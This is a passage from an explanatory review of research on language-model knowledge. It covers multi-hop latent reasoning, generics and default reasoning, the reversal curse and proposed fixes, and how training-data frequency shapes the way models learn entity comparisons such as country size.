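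All four models recalled the individual facts. If they could write out their reasoning, they usually also answered questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than guessing. A transformer processes text layer by layer, so it can only use the first fact to find the second if it stores the second in a later layer. Balesni and colleagues made Llama 3 store the facts in the right order, but this didn't help. They suspect that a model learns "Hay" as the answer in one fact and as the starting point in the other, without connecting the two.

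When both facts appeared in the same fine-tuning document, Llama 3 could answer some of the two-step questions. Balesni and colleagues point out that "Russ" then appears before "Showing" in the training text, so the model can learn to connect the two directly. This is the same co-occurrence explanation, applied to words in a document instead of a sentence.

The models did better when they had learned one of the facts in pre-training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that fictional people had particular favourite programming languages, such as Scala, then asked when a person's favourite language was released or who created it. Llama 3 answered correctly about 20% of the time without writing out its reasoning. It knew the fact about the language in only about 65% of cases, so it made the connection in perhaps a third of the cases where it knew that fact. This is similar to learning that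 an unfamiliar animal is a bird and concluding that it can fly, and it suggests that models can sometimes apply the properties of a well-known class to a new member.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) moved the test to pre-training. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For people whose facts the text never combined, the models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Going from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-step questions about these people reached 76%, but for everyone else it stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine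 versions of the experiment.

Much of that 76% may be recall, because the added text had already combined facts about those same people. If the same held for everyday knowledge, models would need text that connects robins with flying to learn that robins fly. But the models were small, and the facts in the invented text were arbitrary, such as who a person's friend is. The text had no class like "bird", whose many members share many properties.

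### Larger models, without writing out their reasoning

Two-step questions about real people are easier to ask, but the answers are harder to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" because her name often appears near the country's. They therefore left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training.

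Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models to immediately answer questions that join facts few people would write about together, such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
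| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

This is the best evidence that large models can combine facts from separate documents without writing anything out. Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were scored with filler text after the question, a count from 1 to 300, which raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly, and some hidden reasoning may have inflated its score. When Greenblatt chose facts that seemed better known, Opus 4's score rose to 52%, but Gemini's fell slightly. Even at 60%, Gemini failed many questions about facts that such models usually know, and no model did much better than guessing on four-step questions.

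### With the facts in the prompt

Models generally do better when the facts are in their prompt. Llama 3, which couldn't combine facts it had learned from separate documents, could often do so when the prompt contained them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two settings using facts about classes and properties. They took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. One article might state that "gruds" (dogs) are "abmes" (mammals), and another that "abmes" are "rony" (warm-blooded).

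Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at concluding that gruds are rony when it had the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. But for one set of questions, the articles gave only a category's parent, as if we knew only that robins are birds. These questions stayed hard even with the articles in the prompt, which helped very little. For their largest data sets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, which may have left out some facts the questions needed.

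They also had a model read the articles, write down what followed from them, and add these conclusions to the fine-tuning text. Fine-tuning then often did better than putting the articles in the prompt. A model can therefore learn the conclusions through training if a person or another model writes them down first.

Models don't always make such inferences even when the prompt contains the facts they need. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 base models of up to eight billion parameters and gave them short texts with three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When asked for Bob's birth year without writing out their reasoning, most did about as well as guessing, which would score 33%. The eight-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came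 in between. *COMPS* (2022), a test of older models, found that they could extend properties to an invented "wug" but fell to chance when the prompt also contained distracting content.

Chat models use class membership when a prompt states a new property. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, asked four of them questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The models were right for 79% to 90% of pairs. Half the pairs were a class and one of its members, so guessing would score 50%. The models were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two things were more similar, and their answers had correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure based on human judgments. In experiments by the psychologist Steven Sloman, people also extended new properties from birds to robins more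 readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds.

### Penguins and broken engines

"Birds fly" is true in general, but people have good reason not to apply it to every bird, since penguins and ostriches don't fly. This makes the experiments above harder to interpret, because a model that raises the probability of "fly" only slightly for an unfamiliar bird may be allowing for exceptions rather than failing to make the inference.

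Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of reasoning with statements like "birds fly". In one pattern, the model is told that birds fly, that penguins are birds that don't fly, and that Tweety is a penguin, and it should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. Several of the leading models did well, but results varied widely. Most models either treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly" or failed to separate reasonable conclusions from certain ones. Asking models to write out their reasoning lowered the scores of the better ones by 11 points on average, even though it helps a lot with two-step questions. Experts in logic supplied the answer key, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken note that people often don't follow these patterns either.

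All the premises were in the prompt, so the study doesn't show whether pre-training teaches models when a property applies. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) examined this in Pythia and OLMo 3 base models with 199 pairs such as airplanes and "fast". "Red airplanes are fast" should be about as likely as "Airplanes are fast", and "Airplanes with broken engines are fast" should be much less likely. But the models scored the property higher with an irrelevant detail, like the color red, than with one that rules the property out, like broken engines, in only 45% to 58% of cases. This is about chance level, and larger models did no better.

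In most cases, the models even gave "fast" a higher score after "Slow airplanes are" than after "Airplanes with broken engines are". We would expect this if "slow" makes other words about speed more likely, regardless of what the sentence means. But how often a category and its property appear together explained little of the overall results. The correlation with pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of this co-occurrence, was near zero for the smaller Pythia models and at most 0.14 for the larger ones.

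Mun and colleagues then trained a model with 68 million parameters on stories containing two invented categories, and varied how the text described them. When the text only repeated the rule, the model followed it but almost never adjusted for circumstances that should strengthen it. When the text described only exceptions, the model mostly lost the rule. A mixture of rules, examples, exceptions and explanations worked best, but even then the model ordered only 51% of the comparisons correctly.

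## Facts learned in one direction only

A model that learns "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A". In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Pfeiffer's son, even though the same fact answers both questions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports this weakness in every model tested.

### Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son

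Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It was right 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they then gave it each parent's name and asked for the child, GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs.

Some drop was to be expected in this comparison because the 1,573 pairs were the ones GPT-4 had just got right in one direction. OpenAI may also have tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private people, but Llama-1 base models, which have had no such tuning, were also much better at naming the parent than the child. The comparison also can't account for how often the training text put each name first, which nobody outside the companies knows.

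Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as Daphne Barrington directing a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter model answered new questions correctly.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
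|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a whole description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse order, the models did not favour the correct name. Eleven of the 12 fine-tuned GPT-3 models gave it a slightly lower probability than a random name, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

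Berglund and colleagues found that models still failed to reverse facts learned in training when they varied model size from 350 million to 175 billion parameters or made the data set more than ten times as large. Adding facts about other people stated in both orders, which could have taught a model that such statements are reversible, didn't help either. Yet GPT-4 had no trouble reversing a statement in its prompt, so the difficulty lay in what training had stored.

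### Why the order matters

Because a GPT-style model predicts each word from the words before it, the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" trains the probability of the film given the name. The question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" needs the probability of the name given the film. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(name | film) = p(film | name) × p(name) / p(film)

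A program that had all three quantities on the right for every name could work out the answer. A transformer has to get from the film to the name directly, without searching through names, and nothing in the sentence has trained it to do so.

Berglund and colleagues suggest that training changes how the model represents Daphne Barrington, so that the film becomes easier to predict from her name. Changing the representation of the film would also be useful, but the correction depends only on the model's error in predicting the film. In 2024 Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified transformer with one layer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B and leaves the weight from B to A unchanged.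 The probability of predicting B from A approaches one, while the probability of predicting A from B never rises above chance.

Plain co-occurrence cannot explain this asymmetry, because the count and the PMI score for Tom Cruise and Mary Lee Pfeiffer are the same whichever of them the question mentions. A rule that picks the name sharing the most documents with the name in the question would probably answer "Tom Cruise" to the question that GPT-4 failed, since few texts mention Pfeiffer without her son. Given "Tom Cruise", the same rule would probably pick a co-star instead of his mother.

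Counts that record order, as Church and Hanks's did, fit the results better. Articles about a celebrity usually name the celebrity before the mother, and few texts begin with the mother. Berglund and colleagues also cite work by Roger Grosse and others, who estimated how much individual training passages affect a model's answers. Passages that named the two things in the same order as the test had far more influence than those that named them in reverse.

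More text of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens because, under Zipf's law, some rare facts will appear in only one order.

People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. But Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which learning something in one order didn't help people at all with the reverse order.

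### Five biographies instead of one

In two 2023 papers from the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li controlled the order of facts by writing all the training text. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography had six sentences and began with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

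When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model learned to recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, which read the text 1,350 times, also failed. The table shows how accuracy changed when the text presented the same facts in more varied ways.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
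|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could predict the employer only about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, at any point before the word just ahead of the employer's name. At that word, it was almost always right. The model had in effect learned that someone who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only Anya's name has none of those cues. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name.

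Every version of the text about Anya contained both her name and her employer, so the results depend on more than whether the two appear together. The model attaches a fact to whatever reliably comes before it, and when the text varies, the name is the only reliable cue. Calderon and colleagues found that the largest models store most facts from little-read Wikipedia pages but often fail to recall them. This may be partly because such facts probably appear in few wordings.

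When only some of the people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, had varied biographies, the model also answered many more questions about the others correctly. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into the pre-training text raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with a single biography per person.

### Looking up, sorting and comparing

In the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether models that could answer nearly every direct question about a person could also identify the person from the facts. The models almost always failed, even when given all six facts and asked only for the first name. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some of the facts came before the name.

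They also asked for judgments that depend on a stored fact. Some questions were about a person's birth month, and others used an invented "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 for each of 100 subjects of study. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these questions about 50,000 people and tested them on another 50,000. In one version the models answered immediately, and in the other they first wrote down the relevant fact, such as "October".

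| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than he was? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is her subject luckier than his? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The right-hand column shows that the models had the facts and could learn the invented scores, but could not retrieve a fact and use it in the same step. They needed 10,000 examples to reach 75.9% accuracy on the question about even months, even though it involves sorting only twelve months into two groups. Practice at writing the fact down did little to improve their immediate answers. Similarly, some models could give a person's full birth date but not the year alone, because the year always came after the month and day in the training text.

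When shown a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It could find the preceding verse of the Bible by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number, because Bibles print numbers both before and after each verse. When GPT-4 had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had seen less text about the older group. But birth dates within one decade are also closer together, so a rough idea of when someone lived is less useful for deciding who was born earlier.

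They concluded that larger models would not easily overcome these limits. This now looks too pessimistic for operations that run in the learned direction, since Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro could join two facts 60% of the time without writing anything down. The evidence from newer models on reverse lookup is harder to interpret.

### Text that implies a fact

Zhang and colleagues offer a different account of why stored facts are hard to use. They distinguish co-occurrence statistics from factual associations, and measure which of the two a model has learned with a pair of ratios:

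comparison ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(another city | the same words)

negation ratio = p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / p(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned only which words go together will have a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio near 1. If it has learned the fact, both should be well above 1. Training on plain statements of the invented facts produced the first pattern, and training on the indirect passages about coloured cities produced the second. Models often handle "not" badly, which could by itself keep the negation ratio near 1. But the models started out the same in both cases, so the training text must account for the difference.

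The indirect passages work because the colours differ between passages. To predict "green" after "The capital city of Andoria is colored in", the model has to recall Copperton and then find its colour a few lines earlier in the passage. Training therefore strengthens the model's recall of Copperton from Andoria, even though "Copperton" is not the next word.

Training on the indirect passages also improved the answers to reverse questions, such as "Which city is famous for its lion?" The score of the eight-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 model rose from 52.5% after plain statements to 97.5%. This is weaker evidence of a two-way association than it seems. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the coloured cities come first and the country comes last. If the passages about animals have the same layout, the reverse question follows the order of the training text. The perfect score on the ordinary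 question would then be stronger evidence, because the answer to that question came first in training. Even the 52.5% is far above the near-zero scores that Berglund and colleagues report, perhaps because each question came with five worked examples and there were only 20 cities to choose from.

According to Zhang and colleagues, plain statements teach a model little of the factual association because learning the co-occurrence pattern soon reduces the training loss to its minimum, which leaves no errors to learn from. Their remedy uses the earlier finding that models store these two kinds of knowledge mostly in different layers. They fine-tune the model as usual, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their values before fine-tuning, and train it on the same text again. The reset removes most of the co-occurrence pattern, so the errors return and the lowest third continues to learn.

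They also tested both methods on MQuAKE-T, a set of facts recently added to Wikipedia. The table gives scores for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Invented facts, multiple choice | Invented facts, two-step questions | Wikipedia facts, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 27.4% |
| Plain statements | 58.2% | 38.8% | 61.3% |
| Plain statements, with forgetting | 71.3% | 51.2% | 66.2% |
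| Indirect passages | 98.8% | 92.5% | 74.6% |

Both methods also work on real facts, but the gains are smaller. On two-step questions, the indirect passages beat plain statements by 54 points for invented facts and by 13 for Wikipedia facts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gain on Wikipedia facts was 8 points. When the researchers trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, for which they had no indirect version, forgetting raised the smaller model's score on a third test only from 30.9% to 33.0%. To turn ordinary text into indirect passages, a person or a model would have to find the facts and rewrite them.

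The separation of the two kinds of knowledge by layer is also only a tendency. When Zhang and colleagues trained just the lowest third of the layers from the start, the model did no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, probably because those layers then learned the co-occurrence pattern.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Recent models still show a reversal gap. Calderon and colleagues asked models for the second of two names in a Wikipedia passage (the direct order) and for the first (the reverse). Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Of the 13 models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no drop. The gap is far smaller than in Berglund and colleagues' celebrity test, but that test used parents who are mostly known only through their children. Many facts in Wikipedia probably appear elsewhere in both orders, so the result does not show that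 larger models have learned to reverse a fact they have read in only one order.

When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap between the two directions narrowed from 9 points to 2. The gap disappeared in multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better on the reverse questions and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

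The multiple-choice result has a simpler explanation. If the question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and the options include Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and retrieve where the band first played, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may work similarly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes that reasoning helps with simple facts by giving the model more computation before it answers and by bringing up related facts that make the right one easier to retrieve. A model that writes down several Manchester bands could check each of them in the forward direction. If so, the model could produce both results with the fact stored in only one direction.

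### Supplying the missing direction

The most direct remedy is to put both orders in the training text. Golovneva and colleagues do this without writing new sentences by training the model on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order, leaving names intact so that "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" stays readable. These models did better than ordinary ones on standard tests when both were trained on the same amount of text, and far better on reversal when both were trained with the same amount of computation.

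In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead add sentences to the training data that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A model with one billion parameters answered 50% of reversed questions correctly with these sentences, and almost none without them. A small table suggests why this could work. Suppose training has taught a model to produce Alice from Alice, Bob from Bob, and Bob from Alice.

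| | Produces Alice | Produces Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Given Alice | strong | strong |
| Given Bob | ? | strong |

In the simplest table that fits, one row is a multiple of the other, so the empty cell also has a strong link. Training tends to favour simple solutions like this, and Ma and colleagues use such a tendency to prove that even a one-layer transformer can avoid the reversal curse. But the same tendency may lead a model to reverse statements that should not be reversed. For example, if Alice's parent is Bob, Bob's parent is not Alice.

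Other researchers changed how the model learns. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. Fine-tuning Llama with a method that lets it use the words on both sides of a gap raised its score by about 70 points.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines why training models to fill in hidden words helps them answer reversed questions. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-large on sentences with words hidden. They fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on complete sentences, each preceded by a copy with words hidden. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, BERT-large answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%. Gemma scored near zero with ordinary next-word training, although many of the other facts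 in its text appeared in both orders. Both methods also scored zero when the researchers hid other words but never the name that came first. Filling blanks therefore helped because it trained the models to predict the first name from the rest of the sentence.

The models also seemed to store the two directions separately. The internal state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from certain pairs of different facts, though it might have missed a more complicated link. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the same separation affects attempts to correct a stored fact, since a change made through one question may have no effect when the question is reversed.

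### Models that fill blanks in any order

Masked diffusion models start from a text consisting only of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Jeon and colleagues explain why this could help with reversal even when the training text has only one order. In a one-layer model, the support that a visible word B gives to the answer A at a blank is

support = α × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. In many current designs, only α depends on word positions. Learning to fill "___ is B" with A raises Y(A, B), and the model can use the same value to fill "B is ___" if the blank still attends to B.

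They tested this with pairs of letters that always appeared in one order. One-layer diffusion models got 34% to 56% of the reversed pairs right, compared with 0% for a next-word model. Accuracy also changed as predicted when they altered how the model encodes position. In sequences of ten tokens, it was 11.5% with a method that makes Y depend on position, 43.1% with a common method that affects only α, and 99.8% with one that keeps the attention scores for the two orders perfectly correlated. The theory covers only one layer, but a larger diffusion model, LLaDA, showed the same signs.

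It is less clear how well large diffusion models do on actual questions. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter model LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on questions in the same order. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.0% of the time, "Who is B's child?" 46.7% and "Whose parent is B?" 24.9%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to the reversal curse. But the model scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the same answer as the first question, in the trained direction. Much of the loss must therefore come from the unfamiliar wording. Hiding whole names instead of parts of them, and adding some text in both orders, raised the two reversed scores only to 49.8% and 26.3%.

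*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its diffusion model did about 4% better on reversed questions than on forward ones and showed no reversal curse at any amount of training data.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to how transformers represent concepts, which they suspect is inconsistent and mixes concepts together. Their model learns by predicting the representation of what is missing instead of its exact words, and it could reverse facts without seeing reversed text or later words. This is a stricter test than filling blanks, because the model never practises the reverse prediction.

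## How answers to "which country is larger?" change during training

Brazil covers 8.5 million square kilometres and France about 552,000. But France appears 211.5 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and Brazil only 67.3 million times. When asked which is larger, a model could compare the areas and answer "Brazil", name the country that appears more often in its training text and answer "France", or pick whichever country comes first or last in the question. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, worked out which of these three methods best describes a model's answers at each stage of training.

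### Why the better-known country is a good guess

People also guess from familiarity. Goldstein and Gigerenzer, in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, as did all the Germans, about half of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Newspapers write more about large cities, so having heard of a city is evidence of its size. The Americans couldn't use this clue because they knew both names.

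A language model can use a graded version of the rule, because it has read some names more often than others. Across 215 countries and territories, the logarithm of a country's area and the logarithm of its mentions in OLMo-2's training text have a correlation of r = 0.62. If the two logarithms follow a joint normal distribution, the more often mentioned country is also the larger one in this share of pairs:

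1/2 + arcsin(r)/π = 0.5 + 0.669/3.142 ≈ 0.71

A model that knows no geography could get about 71% right by naming the country that the text mentions more often, while guessing would score 50%. This rule wrongly picks France over Brazil. It also picks Germany over France, because the text mentions Germany slightly more often, although France is about one and a half times as large. If the question asks for the smaller country, the same rule is right only about 29% of the time.

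This habit is also the easiest one to learn. Before a model has learned to use context, the best it can do is give each word a probability equal to the word's share of the text. Then, whatever the question,

log [p(France) / p(Brazil)] = log [count(France) / count(Brazil)]

and the model favours "France" by about three to one. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that four models, including transformers and older designs, all passed through an early stage in which their predictions approached these raw word frequencies. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) proposes that models next learn which word tends to follow which, then longer sequences. It argues that some grammatical errors survive to the end of training because two-word statistics point the wrong way at that stage. Of the 14 groups of errors that the researchers considered a useful test, they judged that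 12 fit this explanation, but the judgments were qualitative.

### Adding comparisons to a small model's text

Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch on about a billion tokens, which each model read twice. Models of this size did not learn to compare countries from natural text alone, so the researchers mixed in sentences that state the answer, beginning "By total area, among the two countries A and B, the larger country is". These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the text. At 0.1%, the text contained roughly 50,000 of them.

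They saved a checkpoint every 200 training steps and asked it about each pair of countries in both orders. A logistic regression then predicted the model's choices:

p(model picks e₁) = σ(b + w₁ log [count(e₁)/count(e₂)] + w₂ log [v(e₁)/v(e₂)])

Here e₁ is the country named first, count is the number of times the model has read the name so far, and v is the true area. For France and Brazil, in base-10 logarithms, the frequency feature is +0.50 and the area feature is −1.19, so they favour different answers. The constant b measures a preference for the first or last position. A preference for a particular country can't affect b, because every country appears equally often in both positions. Chan and colleagues also tried other features, such as how often the two names appear together and the countries' populations, but these three gave the best fit.

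To measure how much a feature matters, the researchers removed it and recorded how much the regression's accuracy fell. If the regression predicts 90% of the model's choices with all three features and 72% without the areas, the areas have a drop-one accuracy of 18 points. This measure shows which features predict the answers, not how the network produces them. It also understates the importance of features that overlap. Larger countries are mentioned more often, so if the regression loses either area or number of mentions, the other partly replaces it.

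| Task sentences | Frequency | Position | Correct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.01% | the same | lasts to the end | never appears |
| 0.1% | the same | short | from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | the same | absent | within the first 1,000 steps |

Step 200 was the first saved checkpoint, so the frequency phase may have peaked earlier. By the end of training, at step 7,560, the area feature had a drop-one accuracy of 18 points in the models with 1% task sentences.

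Accuracy falls in the position phase. A model that always names the first country is right exactly half the time when it is given every pair in both orders, which is worse than following frequency. Chan and colleagues don't know why the phase occurs. They suggest it might come from attention heads that copy words from earlier in the text. Such heads would help with ordinary prediction, where names often recur, and could favour one position without the model having any information about area.

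Chan and colleagues tested whether the models with 0.1% or more task sentences had only memorised the answers. They trained another model with 1% task sentences but left out 20% of the country pairs (4,644 pairs). The area feature became about as important on those pairs as on the others, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

The model may still have learned little about area itself. Each country appears in many comparisons, so a model could learn from the task sentences alone that Russia is nearly always the larger country and Malta the smaller, and use this to rank pairs it hasn't seen. This explanation seems more likely because the models without task sentences never learned to compare. It would also explain why the models with task sentences succeeded, while Allen-Zhu and Li's small models, which had to retrieve and compare two people's subjects of study at once, did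 little better than guessing.

### Making every country equally common

Chan and colleagues then changed how often the text mentioned each country. In the natural text, the most common country appeared 165,998 times and the least common 26 times. They made a uniform version by selecting passages so that nearly all countries appeared about 10,000 times. They also made two versions of the task sentences, one with the usual uneven country frequencies and one with even ones, and trained models on all four combinations, each with 0.1% task sentences.

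Models trained on uneven natural text had a strong early frequency phase whichever task sentences they read. The phase was much weaker with even natural text, and it nearly disappeared when the task sentences were even too. The correct comparison appeared earliest and became strongest when both were even, and was weakest when both were uneven. Results were similar for comparisons of countries' GDP.

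For people's birth years, the task sentences mattered more. The frequency phase was strong until about step 1,000 when the frequencies in those sentences were uneven, and weaker when they were even. Even the most common person appeared only 9,598 times in the natural text, and some people never appeared, so the task sentences probably made up a larger share of the training text about them.

Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is causal evidence. But the weaker frequency phase is nearly guaranteed, since a model can't favour the more common country when all are equally common. The faster learning is more informative, though the experiment can't show whether the model learns sooner because the shortcut no longer works or because it sees far more text about rare countries, up from as few as 26 mentions to about 10,000.

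Selecting passages also changes the mix of topics. Chan and colleagues note that an even selection may have fewer passages about American politics and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

Some of the bias remained after the frequency phase ended. In the models trained on uneven text, accuracy stayed higher until the end of training on pairs where the correct country was the more common one.

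### The same phases in OLMo-2

The OLMo-2 models learned from natural text without added comparisons. Chan and colleagues applied the same regression to 26 checkpoints of each of the four sizes. The table shows how often the models correctly named the larger country.

| Tokens read | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion | 62.9% | 68.0% | 68.2% | 61.5% |
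| 1 trillion | 45.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% | 79.8% |
| 3 trillion | 57.5% | 56.6% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Last checkpoint (3.9 to 5 trillion) | 60.9% | 64.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |

The two smaller models ended up slightly less accurate than they had been after 17 billion tokens. In the regression, frequency mattered briefly at the start, then position became the main factor, while the effect of area stayed near zero throughout. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare countries correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the largest model after about 400 billion.

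Scores also fell as the models moved from answering by frequency to answering by position. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.0% to 53.4% between 17 and 21 billion training tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 68.2% to 53.7% between 17 and 26 billion. A model answering purely by position would score 50%. Scores vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next, so the timing is approximate.

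The first public checkpoints come after billions of tokens, when much of the frequency phase may be over. Chan and colleagues therefore retrained the smallest model for its first 1,000 steps and tested it on nine comparisons: the areas of countries, the areas and populations of US states, people's birth years, the release years and box-office takings of films, and the endowments, founding years and student numbers of universities. Frequency was the strongest feature in seven of the nine from step 200 onwards.

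The exceptions were box-office takings and state populations, where the true value was the strongest predictor of the model's choices, though by at most 5.4 points. Chan and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the model was inaccurate on both comparisons even at the end of training. Another possibility is that these two quantities are also measures of fame. People write more about successful films and populous states, and a count of the word "Washington" is a poor guide to how often people mention the state. The true value may therefore have predicted the model's choices better than the word count did, even if the model was only following fame.

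The researchers tested the largest model on all nine comparisons in both directions, for example asking for the smaller country as well as the larger. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the strongest feature in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value. They take this as a sign that the model was not using partial knowledge of the answers. But drop-one accuracy would be just as high if the model reliably named the rarer country when asked for the smaller one, so that measure alone can't rule out partial knowledge. Some comparisons skipped a phase, and the model never learned some of them well, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

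The position phase was also less uniform than its name suggests. The table gives the share of pairs for which the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same position in both orders, and the share for which it chose the same answer in both. Chan and colleagues selected the first four rows because position mattered there, and the last for contrast.

| Comparison | Tokens read | Always the first | Always the second | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders |
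|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's birth years | 84 billion | 0.1% | 72.5% | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| Films' box office | 1 trillion | 42.3% | 0.3% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| Universities' founding years | 1 trillion | 0.9% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Universities' student numbers | 5 trillion | 37.2% | 0.3% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Countries' areas | 5 trillion | 8.2% | 4.6% | 78.1% | 9.1% |

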